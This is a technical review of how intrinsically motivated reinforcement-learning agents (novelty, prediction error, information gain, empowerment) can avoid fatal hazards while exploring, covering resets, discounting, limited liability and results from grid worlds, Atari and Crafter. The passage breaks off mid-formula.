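# Hazard avoidance for intrinsically motivated agents: surviving while continuing to explore

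## Intrinsic drives, hazards and survival: the basic concepts

Hazard avoidance for intrinsically motivated agents is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and observing the results. An intrinsically motivated agent acts on a built-in drive, such as one towards novelty, information or control, rather than to earn a reward set by a task. It can explore a maze, a video game or a building without anyone giving it a goal, but the same drive can lead it into states that destroy or disable it. The problem is to keep the agent alive and able to act while it continues to explore.

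Avoiding hazards while continuing to explore is a special case of safe exploration, which Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named as one of five practical research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote that a learning agent has to take actions whose consequences it does not understand well, and that a badly chosen action may destroy the agent or trap it in states it cannot escape. Their example was an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

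### Agents, environments and rewards

Researchers usually model an agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position and battery charge. An action is a move the agent can make in that state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The agent receives a numerical reward at each step, and learning means finding a policy with a high expected total reward.

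Most work also uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, model discounting as a probability of 1 − γ, at every step, of passing into an end state where nothing further happens. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore plans as if it had a 1% chance of dying at each step, whatever state it is in.

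In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward for a particular task, but an intrinsic reward needs no task. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a reward computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, emphasises that the motivation comes from the agent's own architecture and not from learned associations between actions and rewards. Engineers often add an intrinsic reward to a task reward as a bonus for exploring, but a purely intrinsically motivated agent maximises only the intrinsic reward.

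### Four intrinsic rewards

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic rewards, sorted by whether each depends on the agent's predictions, the distribution of states it visits, or the link between its choices and their outcomes. Four basic types are enough to understand most work on hazards.

A novelty reward grows as the agent has seen the visited state less often. One version, which Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, used, is

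novelty(s) = −log [ N(s) / N ],

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and N is the number of visits to all states. With logarithms to base 2, a state that makes up half of the agent's experience pays 1 and a state that makes up one sixty-fourth of it pays 6. A tourist who always turns into the least familiar street follows roughly this rule.

Prediction error pays the agent for being wrong. The agent has a model f that predicts the next state from the current state s and action a, and its reward is proportional to the distance between the prediction and the state s′ that actually follows:

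prediction error = ½ ‖ f(s, a) − s′ ‖.

Prediction error is the gap between what an agent expects and what happens, as when someone climbing a staircase in the dark expects one more step than there is. It is one of the oldest intrinsic rewards and still a strong one. Keller and colleagues found that a simple prediction-error reward excelled in the open-ended game Craftax.

Information gain is the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. If p(w) is the probability the agent gave to a possible world w before the observation, and q(w) the probability it gives afterwards, then

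information gain = Σ q(w) log [ q(w) / p(w) ],

with the sum running over all possible worlds. Take a new house with four unlabelled switches, one of which works the hall lamp. If the first switch lights the lamp, the question is settled and the gain is 2 bits. If it does not, three candidates remain and the gain is about 0.4 bits. Once the resident knows the right switch, pressing it again brings no gain at all.

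Empowerment measures control. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions A and the states S′ that follow:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

H stands for entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and the maximum is taken over all ways of choosing actions. The formula gives higher values to states where many different outcomes are possible and the agent's action determines which one occurs. In Belikov's example, a grid cell with four free neighbours gives 2 bits, since the agent can reliably reach any of four places. In a corner, two of the moves leave the agent where it is, so there are three distinguishable outcomes and about 1.6 bits. In an everyday example from Amodei and colleagues, a person locked in a small room has low empowerment, and a person with the key has more.

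None of these formulas has a term for harm. Amodei and colleagues point out that a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, no more than a light switch. An intrinsically motivated agent avoids a hazard only if the hazard happens to lower its reward or someone has added something to the drive.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data removes, while aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains no matter how much data an agent collects. For example, a gambler may not know whether a coin is fair. A few hundred tosses will settle that, but the result of the next toss will still be random.

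Whether an agent is rewarded for prediction error or for information gain affects where it spends its time. Mantiuk and colleagues imagine a child with two new toys, one that lights up whenever the child presses a button and one that flickers at random whatever the child does. The flickering toy keeps producing a prediction-error reward because its next flicker is always partly unpredictable. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that rewards based on information gain fade to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about how its environment works. In practice, an agent seeking information can still be drawn to randomness, which is dangerous near a hazard. Mantiuk and colleagues built a grid world with lava and with slippery ice, on which the agent moves partly at random. Their information-seeking agent kept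 returning to the ice to predict it better, and often slid into the lava.

### Hazards, traps and resets

A hazard is a state or transition that destroys the agent, disables it or causes serious harm. The standard model of death is an absorbing state, which *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) describes as a state the agent stays in whatever action it takes. Empowerment in an absorbing state is zero because no action there makes any difference.

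An agent can also become trapped without dying. A trap is a region from which the agent can no longer reach the rest of the environment, whether or not it can still act. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a skier who goes down into a valley with no lift. The skier is unhurt and can move about, but cannot get back up. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) note a similar case in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, in which a robot arm pushes an object out of its own reach. The arm still works, but it can no longer get to any state in which it holds the object.

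An environment without traps is ergodic, meaning that every state can be reached from every other under some policy, so the agent can undo every mistake. Many guarantees about exploration assume this. Moldovan and Abbeel object that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technicality although most physical systems lack it. A crashed helicopter, for example, does not recover on its own. Irreversibility also comes in degrees. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure it by the time and energy needed to undo a change, so smashing a jar is far less reversible than unscrewing its lid. Death is the extreme case, because no amount of time or energy can undo it.

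Simulations hide much of this because the experimenter can start again. Training usually runs in episodes, and the software returns the agent to a starting state after each one. Sharma and colleagues estimate that typical benchmarks reset the agent every 100 to 1,000 steps, often after a few seconds or minutes of operation. "Death" may then only end an episode. The agent loses what it would have collected in the remaining steps, keeps what it has learned, and tries again. Christov-Moore and colleagues reserve the word "mortal" for agents that face states from which no outside reset rescues them. Such agents cannot use an algorithm that learns to avoid a hazard, such as lava, through repeated fatal encounters with it.

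### The conflict between learning and surviving

The agent learns which states are deadly by trying actions, but a fatal trial cannot be repeated. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this problem with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. Trying an action could trap the agent in low reward, but avoiding it could mean missing the high reward. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee a good outcome.

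Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a human example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. As a boy, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

Intrinsic rewards make the conflict between exploration and survival worse. An agent can enter a deadly state at most once in a single life, so the state's novelty never wears off. Information gain has a related problem, since a first fall into lava may be very informative, but the agent can no longer use the information.

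To avoid a fatal hazard, an agent needs some knowledge that does not come from the fatal trial itself. Amodei and colleagues ask whether a person who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and remark that it takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. Moldovan and Abbeel make the same point about models. An agent can learn about a danger such as a cliff before reaching it if its beliefs about different states are linked, but not if it treats each state as a separate unknown.

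Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, observe that poor performance during learning is tolerable but that safety has to hold in every episode. Every policy the agent uses while learning must therefore be safe, not just the final one.

### Where avoidance can come from

Some drives already favour survival. An empowerment-seeking agent has a reason to stay out of absorbing states because it would have no control there. Under the maximum occupancy principle of Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), described in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, death is unattractive because it ends the variety of future actions and states. This approach needs no list of hazards, but it does need a model in which the hazard appears as a loss of control or variety. It also offers no protection against harm that leaves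 the agent's options intact.

A designer can instead keep the drive and add a constraint, for example by using a constrained Markov decision process, which limits the agent's expected cost to a budget. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) combines the drive with a constraint by sending the agent where its model is uncertain while assuming the worst about safety. Someone must then define what counts as a cost, and the agent usually needs a safe seed, which is a policy or set of states known to be safe before learning starts.

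An agent can avoid the dangerous part of learning by getting outside help. In work by Plaut and colleagues, agents ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations, so they learn about bad actions without taking them. The mentor must be available and must know the danger, or at least avoid it. These approaches can be combined, but all of them need information from a source other than the agent's own fatal mistakes.

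### Measuring success

An agent that never moves is safe but explores nothing, so a measure of safety alone is not informative. Mantiuk and colleagues recorded the number of new states discovered, the number of deaths, and the ratio of discoveries to deaths. Over 10,000 steps, their simpler agent discovered the most when it sought information gain alone, but it died many times. With empowerment alone, it stayed in its starting state and never died. The ratio rewards a balance between discovery and survival, but it has no finite value for an agent that never dies. It also assumes that an agent can die repeatedly, which makes sense only with resets. For a mortal agent, the probability of surviving and the amount discovered while alive are more useful measures.

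Counting states can also mislead, because a new state may teach the agent nothing. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) instead judge exploration by the information acquired. By their criterion, one policy explores at least as well as another if its record of actions and observations can be transformed to reproduce the records the other policy would have produced, to any desired accuracy and in every possible world.

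Their test case is a machine whose alarm either rings once, at a time the agent cannot predict, or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspection, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but then leaves a display switched off, and play, which keeps the display on. During play, the agent's button presses set the digit on the display and the colour is random. The agent already knows this rule, so it can still simulate the display after inspection, but after play it cannot work out whether the alarm will ever ring, because any period of silence is consistent with both a late alarm and none. Play nevertheless maximises empowerment and the prediction-based rewards they tested, and it also maximises their count-based novelty reward over scoring periods of 64 steps or more. The case involves no hazard, and the criterion allows the agent as much time as it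 needs to collect data, so a study of mortal agents has to report survival as well as the criterion.

### The ledge example

As an example of this conflict, suppose an agent chooses once between two rooms. The safe room has 5 units of intrinsic reward left. The far room has 20, but the only way there is a narrow ledge over lava. With probability p the agent falls into the lava and receives 0 units, and with probability 1 − p it reaches the room and collects all 20. Rewards are not discounted, so a unit counts the same whenever the agent receives it.

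The uncertainty about slipping is aleatoric because even an agent that knows p exactly cannot predict whether it will fall this time. An agent that does not know p also has epistemic uncertainty, and the most direct way to reduce it is to step onto the ledge.

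## How resets and episode endings set the cost of death

When a purely curious agent dies, it loses only the intrinsic reward it would have collected had it survived. How much it loses depends partly on the environment and partly on choices in the training code, such as whether rewards from after the game ends count toward the agent's return. The same curiosity can therefore make an agent cautious or reckless.

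### Solving the ledge example

In the ledge example, the safe room is worth 5 units for certain and crossing is worth 20(1 − p) on average. If death is final, the agent crosses whenever

20(1 − p) > 5, which means p < 0.75.

The agent accepts up to a 75% chance of death to enter a room four times as interesting as the safe one. Estimating that chance more accurately would not make the agent more careful, because the gamble maximises expected intrinsic reward.

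More generally, the agent crosses when p is below 1 − S/20, where S is the reward left in the safe room. With 15 units left, it accepts a risk of up to 25%. Once it has explored most of the room and only 1 unit remains, it accepts up to 95%. An agent that uses up nearby novelty becomes more willing to risk death, even though the ledge is as dangerous as before.

Now suppose that a fall only sends the agent back to the start, with its memory intact and the safe room still unexplored. If it tries the ledge once and settles for the safe room after a fall, it expects 20(1 − p) + 5p units. This is more than 5 for every p below 1, so it always tries the ledge. If it can try as often as it likes, it eventually reaches the far room after an average of p/(1 − p) falls, which is 3 at p = 0.75 and 99 at p = 0.99. Simulating 99 falls takes some computing time, but a physical robot may not survive a single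 fall.

Discounting restores part of the penalty for dying, because a restart takes time. If the delay multiplies later rewards by δ, the agent crosses when p < 15/(20 − 5δ). With γ = 0.99 and a restart that takes 100 steps, δ is about 0.37 and the agent accepts a risk of up to 83%. If the restart takes 10 steps, it accepts a risk of up to 97%.

### Whether the return ends at "game over"

The return is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent tries to maximise. In the usual convention, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, an episode ends in an absorbing state where every reward is 0. The learning algorithm counts no rewards after it receives a "done" signal. If the algorithm instead ignores the signal, the return continues past the restart, and dying is worth whatever the agent expects to collect afterwards. This choice changes the agent's incentive to stay alive, even though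 the game is the same.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They removed the "done" signal, so the return continued past death and dying became one more transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring". They did this because the signal can leak information about the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score, since longer games earn more points. An agent trained that way might look curious when it has only learned to prolong the episode.

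Dying usually offered little novelty. Burda and colleagues found that their agents avoided it because it returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks grows more complicated during play, while losing the last life restores the familiar full wall. The agents kept playing because it produced new patterns, and they scored points as a by-product.

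This protection depends on where the game restarts after a death, because the same agent would have a reason to die if the game restarted somewhere new each time. The explanation is also based on observing how the agents played, since the study did not vary how interesting the start was. Curiosity does not always match a game's goals either. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents scored lower than agents acting at random.

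Later that year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, compared the two treatments of death directly. A fixed neural network with random weights converts each screen into a list of numbers, and another network learns to predict that list. The agents received the prediction error as a novelty reward, since it is large on unfamiliar screens. The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game whose first level has 24 rooms full of deadly obstacles.

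*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* explains why curiosity should outlast a "game over" with the example of Alice, a player attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If her return ended at "game over", failure would be worth exactly zero to her, which might make her too cautious. In fact, she only has to replay the opening, which no longer interests her much. The experiment supported this argument. Among agents that received no game score, those whose return continued past death found more rooms, and one run reached 21. Continuing the intrinsic return past death also helped agents rewarded with the game score find more rooms, but the gain was smaller.

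They still cut off returns from the game score at the end of each episode. Otherwise, an agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this endlessly. A novelty reward is harder to exploit this way because it shrinks with repetition.

### Agents that play with danger

Agents can still stay close to hazards when death returns them to a familiar starting point. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agents had collected all the game rewards they could reliably get, the agents often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They behaved similarly in Pitfall!, another platform game.

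The researchers suggested that dangerous states are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience, which keeps their novelty reward high. They did not test this explanation, and the agents were also receiving the game score. Still, the behaviour fits the ledge calculation, in which an agent with little reward left to collect elsewhere loses little by dying. The agent could also receive novelty reward for dying. In one episode they plotted, this reward spiked several times when the agent lost a life, as well as when it narrowly escaped an enemy.

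### Later results on cutting the return

*BYOL-Explore* (2022) showed that an agent can explore widely even when death ends its intrinsic return. The method rewards the agent for errors in predicting a learned summary of future observations. Without the game score, and with the return cut at the end of each episode, the agent visited more than 20 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge on average over three runs. The best published result with random network distillation was 17 rooms, from agents whose intrinsic return continued across episodes.

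In the BYOL-Explore paper, random network distillation visited fewer rooms when the return was cut, as Burda and colleagues' comparison would predict. It matched the published result once the agent had a recurrent policy, which can remember earlier observations. Cutting the return therefore makes exploration harder, but a better method can make up for the loss. All these agents still learned from many deaths, so the results do not show that an agent with only one life could explore as well.

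Researchers also use "episodic" to mean that the agent's record of what it has seen resets with each episode. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Never Give Up, a method that erases one of its two novelty memories at the start of every episode to encourage the agent to visit many different states within that episode. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) found that in MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks, a bonus based only on the current episode worked significantly better than one based on the agent's whole lifetime.

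Erasing the record at every restart can help exploration. But if the return also ran past death, erasing it would weaken the protection that Burda and colleagues observed, because the start would count as new again and dying would renew the nearby rewards.

### Discounting and rewards for staying alive

The discount factor γ determines how much future reward an agent loses by dying. If an agent earns 1 unit per step while alive, its future is worth 100 units with γ = 0.99 and 10 units with γ = 0.9. Suppose a jump risks permanent death but gives a one-off bonus of 5 units if the agent survives. The agent accepts a risk of up to about 5% with γ = 0.99 and up to 33% with γ = 0.9.

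The effect on exploration is less clear. In Burda and colleagues' tests without a game score, agents reached more rooms with γ = 0.999 than with γ = 0.99. When they combined novelty rewards with the game score, raising the discount factor for novelty from 0.99 to 0.999 made performance worse. In these tests, the intrinsic return included rewards received after the agent died, so the results concern longer-term planning more than caution.

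A designer can also pay the agent for being alive. If it receives c units at each of T steps after either choice in the ledge example, and death is final, it crosses when

p < 15 / (20 + cT).

With cT = 80, the highest acceptable risk falls from 75% to 15%. The agent still crosses a safe ledge because the survival bonus is the same in both rooms. A penalty for harm lowers the accepted risk similarly. However, the bonus deters the agent less as T shrinks, and not at all if the agent expects to keep receiving it after a restart.

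Survival can be the whole objective. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) describes a battery-powered agent in a small grid world that learned from survival rewards alone, which gave it a reason to find food but no separate reason to explore. Its typical lifetime grew over training, while an agent acting at random could not survive more than 25 steps.

### When death pays better than living

If rewards are negative and death is worth 0, an agent does best by dying. If a designer subtracts 25 units from both rooms in the ledge example, the safe room is worth −20 and the far room −5. Falling into the lava is still worth 0, so it becomes the best outcome. Subtracting 25 from death as well would restore the original 75% threshold. The agent's choice depends on the value of death relative to life, and many programs implicitly set the value of death to 0.

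Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved this for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly and maximises expected reward. The probabilities the agent assigns to its next observation may add up to less than 1. The paper interprets the shortfall as the chance of death and shows that this is equivalent to an absorbing state with reward 0. If all rewards are non-negative and some available action has a value above zero, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one exists. The first result covers only certain death, so it does not rule out a gamble like the ledge.

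Martin and colleagues also studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns about its environment and that no computer could run in full. Its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it is following tends to zero over time, whatever the true chance. Suppose an agent thinks its surroundings are equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 10% risk of death per step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous possibility a probability of about 11%. Surviving is evidence of safety, but the agent can never observe its own death, which would be evidence of danger. AIXI may still expect death from actions it has not taken.

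Some intrinsic rewards are negative unless a designer corrects them. In *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), an agent learns several distinct skills without a task reward. At each step, a classifier estimates from the current state the probability q that the agent is using its assigned skill. The reward is log q minus the logarithm of the probability of picking that skill by chance. With 20 equally likely skills and natural logarithms, the reward ranges from 0 when the classifier can only guess to about 3 when it is certain of the assigned skill. Without the subtraction, it would range from about −3 to 0, so the agent would do best to end the episode as soon as possible.

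The same problem occurs in imitation learning, in which an agent learns a reward from an expert's behaviour. According to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), positive rewards make agents prolong episodes and negative rewards make them end episodes early, because the reward after termination is implicitly zero. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for both errors with a simple task. The agent can move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards long or short episodes does well in one version and badly in the other.

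One remedy is to give the absorbing state its own reward. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes an algorithm that learns this reward and adds its discounted sum over all later steps to the final reward. With γ = 0.99, an absorbing-state reward of −1 per step lowers the final reward at death by 99.

### Limited liability under a shrinking budget

Even when an agent does suffer losses, they may stop counting at the point of ruin. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analysed an agent that starts with a budget b and adds each reward or loss to it. If the budget reaches zero, the agent stops for good. Because it cannot lose more than it has, it treats a reward R as

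max(−b, R).

With 10 units left, losses of 20 and 100 both count as a loss of 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability, as with shareholders who can lose their investment but do not owe the company's remaining debts. The agent maximises the sum of two terms:

expected capped reward now + expected value of continuing if it survives.

The cap on losses encourages gambling because it leaves out part of the possible loss. But an agent that is ruined loses every later reward, so the value of continuing encourages caution.

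They proved conditions under which each term decides the choice. Let β be the smallest advantage in next-step survival probability that the safest action has over the alternatives at low budgets. Let ε be the most capped reward the agent gives up now by choosing it, and let V_max and V_min be the highest and lowest values of continuing. The agent takes the safest action if

β ≥ (ε + V_max − V_min) / V_max.

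Suppose ε is 8 and V_max exceeds V_min by 20. A survival advantage of 28 percentage points is then enough to guarantee caution if V_max is 100, and 2.8 points are enough if V_max is 1,000. V_max grows with the number of steps left, while the gap usually grows more slowly because an agent with a low budget has time to recover. Such an agent is therefore cautious when many steps remain.

The agent becomes reckless when its budget is low and few steps remain. On the last step, with its budget close to zero, it chooses the action with the largest expected gain and ignores how bad the other outcomes are. If its budget is so large that no run of losses could exhaust it, the agent chooses the action with the highest average reward.

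Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate the change with an assistant that loses its user if the user's satisfaction runs out. Asking for more detail always gains 1 point. A moderate answer gains 10 points 90% of the time and loses 20 otherwise, for an average gain of 7. A very detailed answer gains 10 points 95% of the time and loses 100 otherwise, for an average gain of 4.5. With 10 points of satisfaction and one exchange left, the assistant can lose at most 10 points, so the averages become 1, 8 and 9, and it gives the very detailed answer. When satisfaction is low but more exchanges lie ahead, the best policy is to ask for more detail.

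They also computed the best policies for a gambling game. A silver coin always pays $1, while a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. A player who starts with $1 and has three rounds should begin with gold, which leads to an average final wealth of about $6.88, compared with $6.50 for beginning with silver. With ten rounds, the player should begin with silver, which leads to $11, compared with an average of $10 for beginning with gold.

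The researchers then gave the game to five language models. In the three-round version, the reasoning models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose gold when told to take as much time as they needed, and silver when told to answer quickly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason at length before answering, chose silver. All five chose silver in the ten-round version.

The pattern suggests that more careful calculation can lead a model to take more risks when losses are capped, but the evidence is thin. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present the tests as qualitative examples, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. Correct choices also did not always come from applying the cap correctly. In its ten-round calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro subtracted the full $10 even when the player had less than $10.

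The cap on an agent's loss is most dangerous when someone else bears the rest. Making a catastrophic outcome more negative does not deter an agent that already treats it as losing its whole budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a designer can instead steer the agent away by raising the rewards of a different action, provided that the two actions have no possible outcomes in common. The agents in their analysis pursue money or user satisfaction, but a curious agent's losses have a similar limit. If a fall from the ledge also burned down the building, the agent's own loss would still be only the 5 units it gave up in the safe room.

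## Empowerment and surprise minimisation: avoiding hazards by staying in control

An agent that seeks control has more to lose by dying than a purely curious one, because its reward for controlling a room does not shrink as the room becomes familiar. Empowerment, which rewards an agent for having control, can therefore keep it out of lava even if no one has told it that lava is dangerous. Surprise minimisation, which rewards an agent for keeping its observations familiar, can sometimes protect it too. Both drives favour orderly, manageable places, so they can also discourage exploration.

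### Why empowerment falls near hazards

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) uses a corkscrew as an example. Most people would say it is better to own one, even with no bottle to open, because it gives them an extra option. In a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Randomness lowers it because the agent can no longer choose reliably among those states.

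Take an agent that can move in four directions. In each of these cases, choosing every direction equally often gives the maximum, and empowerment is the difference between the two uncertainties:

| Cell | Uncertainty about the next state | Uncertainty once the action is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor with four free neighbours | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Ice that replaces half of all moves with a random one | 2 bits | 1.55 bits | 0.45 bits |
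| Ice on which every move is random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Lava | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Empowerment is zero both on fully random ice, where many things can happen but the agent has no influence over them, and in lava, where only one thing can happen. Lava is worse for the agent in the long run because it can never leave, whereas it may slide off the ice onto ordinary floor.

One-step empowerment is no lower beside lava than on open floor, because an agent next to a lava cell can still bring about four different outcomes, one of which is its own death. With two moves on an open floor, it can end up in nine different cells, including the one it started from, which gives about 3.2 bits of empowerment. If it stands beside a long strip of lava, and all lava counts as the same dead state, it has seven possible outcomes and about 2.8 bits. The agent can also add up its empowerment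 over all the states it expects to visit, so that stepping into lava means losing all its future control. Christov-Moore and colleagues note that short-term and long-term empowerment generally lead to different actions.

Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, but the resulting aversion to dying has a limit, as the ledge example shows. Suppose that death is final, and that each room provides a fixed amount of empowerment per step for the rest of a long life. If the safe room gives 1 bit per step and the far room gives 2, and the few steps on the ledge are ignored, the agent crosses whenever

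2(1 − p) > 1, which means p < 0.5.

The agent accepts up to a 50% chance of death to double its control. If both rooms offer the same control, it accepts no risk. Unlike a novelty-seeking agent, it does not accept more risk as the safe room becomes familiar, because familiarity does not reduce the empowerment the room offers.

### Curiosity and control in a grid of lava and ice

Mantiuk and colleagues compared control with curiosity in their grid world of lava, ice and walls. The agent starts in the top right corner and has to pass through a bottleneck of walls and lava to get out. It can reach a larger area at the bottom right by a shortcut across slippery ice or by a longer but more reliable route. It can move forward, turn left or turn right. Falling into lava ends the episode.

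Their simpler "tabular" agent keeps a table of how often each action in each position and direction led to each result. They ran it five times with each of five rewards: novelty, information gain, empowerment, the sum of information gain and empowerment, and the product of the two. Information gain alone was the reward that drew the agent to the ice beside the lava, while empowerment alone kept it in its starting state.

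The agent's model helps explain why it stayed put. On ordinary floor, its three actions always have three different results, even when it faces a wall, because standing still differs from turning left or right. Every floor cell therefore has an empowerment of about 1.6 bits once the agent has learned what its actions do there, so moving to another cell gains nothing. Before the agent has tried an action, the model assigns the same probability to every possible next state. A cell where it has tried nothing has an estimated empowerment of 0 bits, the same as lava, so the agent avoided both.

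Adding information gain to empowerment gave the agent a reason to visit unfamiliar cells. The sum was highest where the agent could control what happened but still had more to learn. It explored most of the grid, avoided uncontrollable areas once it recognised them, and made more discoveries per death than it did with information gain alone. However, it still had to learn from experience that the ice was uncontrollable. It could start again after each death, but an agent with only one life might die before learning this.

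The second agent used Dreamer, which learns a compressed model of the world from images, and ran for a million steps. Calculating the maximum in the empowerment formula would have taken too long, so Mantiuk and colleagues measured the agent's control under random actions instead. With this reward alone, the agent explored the corner room where it started but could not get through the bottleneck. Combining information gain with empowerment again helped, but less than it had for the tabular agent.

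Mantiuk and colleagues also trained Dreamer agents in four simpler grids, with or without harmful objects and with predictable or random changes. They trained the agents with only intrinsic rewards, then tested them in new layouts with only a task reward. Novelty and information gain worked best in predictable grids, while empowerment worked better in random ones. The combined rewards generally did at least as well as each reward on its own.

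The agents' behaviour during training suggests why. In predictable grids, the empowerment-seeking agents settled into what the researchers call a "comfort zone", far from walls and lava or near the starting point. In random grids, standing still was not enough to stay in control, so they kept moving. The agents seeking information gain became fixated on randomly moving walls and rarely reached the goal.

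An agent can also get stuck on something it controls too easily. Belikov's example is a switch with many settings, which gives immediate and predictable feedback. He compares this to a person hooked on a computer game, who eventually has to stop because they run out of energy or other resources. He proposes giving the agent an energy level that falls with every action. The agent then has to leave the switch to find more energy, but it can now also die by running out.

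### Empowerment in a larger world

In a richer environment, an agent may have to gather resources before it can gain much control. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, using a fast version of Crafter, a survival game in which the player collects materials, makes tools and fights enemies. The agent has 17 actions and sees only part of the world.

Calculating empowerment exactly is impractical in a game of this size, so the method estimates it using a set of skills, each a different way for the agent to behave. A classifier predicts which skill the agent was using from the state where the skill began and a later state. If it can distinguish many skills, the agent can bring about many different futures from that starting state. A separate policy then learns to reach the states with the highest estimates. In each training episode, this policy runs first, and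 then the agent tries a skill from the state it reached.

After a billion steps, the agents unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best previously reported result for intrinsic exploration with the same amount of training. They gathered wood and saplings, built crafting tables and made tools. Early in training, they also learned to build simple houses out of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared.

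The agents also learned to dodge or kill zombies and skeletons, as expected if death ends an agent's control. Ji and colleagues compare them with an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive, which learned survival skills but not the more complex crafting. The survival results are examples of gameplay, so they show that empowerment can lead agents to protect themselves, but not how reliably.

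The results also depended on what the researchers counted as control. They measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, because an agent rewarded for controlling its own health could benefit from injuring itself. Death still lowers empowerment under this definition, since a dead agent cannot change its inventory, but an injury does not if the agent can still gather and craft as before.

### Empowerment as a safety term

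Researchers have also added empowerment to the reward for a task, to make an agent more careful on its way to a goal. In an early example, Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, trained a simulated ball to cross a square box divided by a thick wall. A narrow tunnel through the wall led more directly to the goal, while a wider one took longer to reach. The ball had less control in the narrow tunnel because it bumped into the sides more often and could reach fewer places in its next five steps. Its reward was

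R = 1 (on reaching the goal) + β × empowerment.

At higher β, the agent preferred the wide tunnel more strongly and took longer to reach the goal. Hitting a wall only pushed the ball back to the nearest surface, so the experiment shows a preference for open space but does not measure how much harm this preference prevents.

Adding empowerment to the reward at every step can also discourage an agent from finishing the task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, and the discount factor was 0.95, so a reward of x per step was worth up to 20x in total. If β × empowerment was above 0.05 per step, the agent could collect more reward by staying in an open area than by reaching the goal. A designer therefore has to keep β low enough that finishing the task yields more reward than staying.

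Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, multiplied the task reward by a measure of empowerment instead. They first had to change the definition, because the usual formula gives infinite empowerment when movement is continuous and perfectly predictable. In principle, such an agent could produce infinitely many distinguishable outcomes through tiny differences in its actions. They replaced it with the logarithm of the volume V that the agent can reach within a fixed time without a collision. The reward became

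reward = closeness to the target × log(cV),

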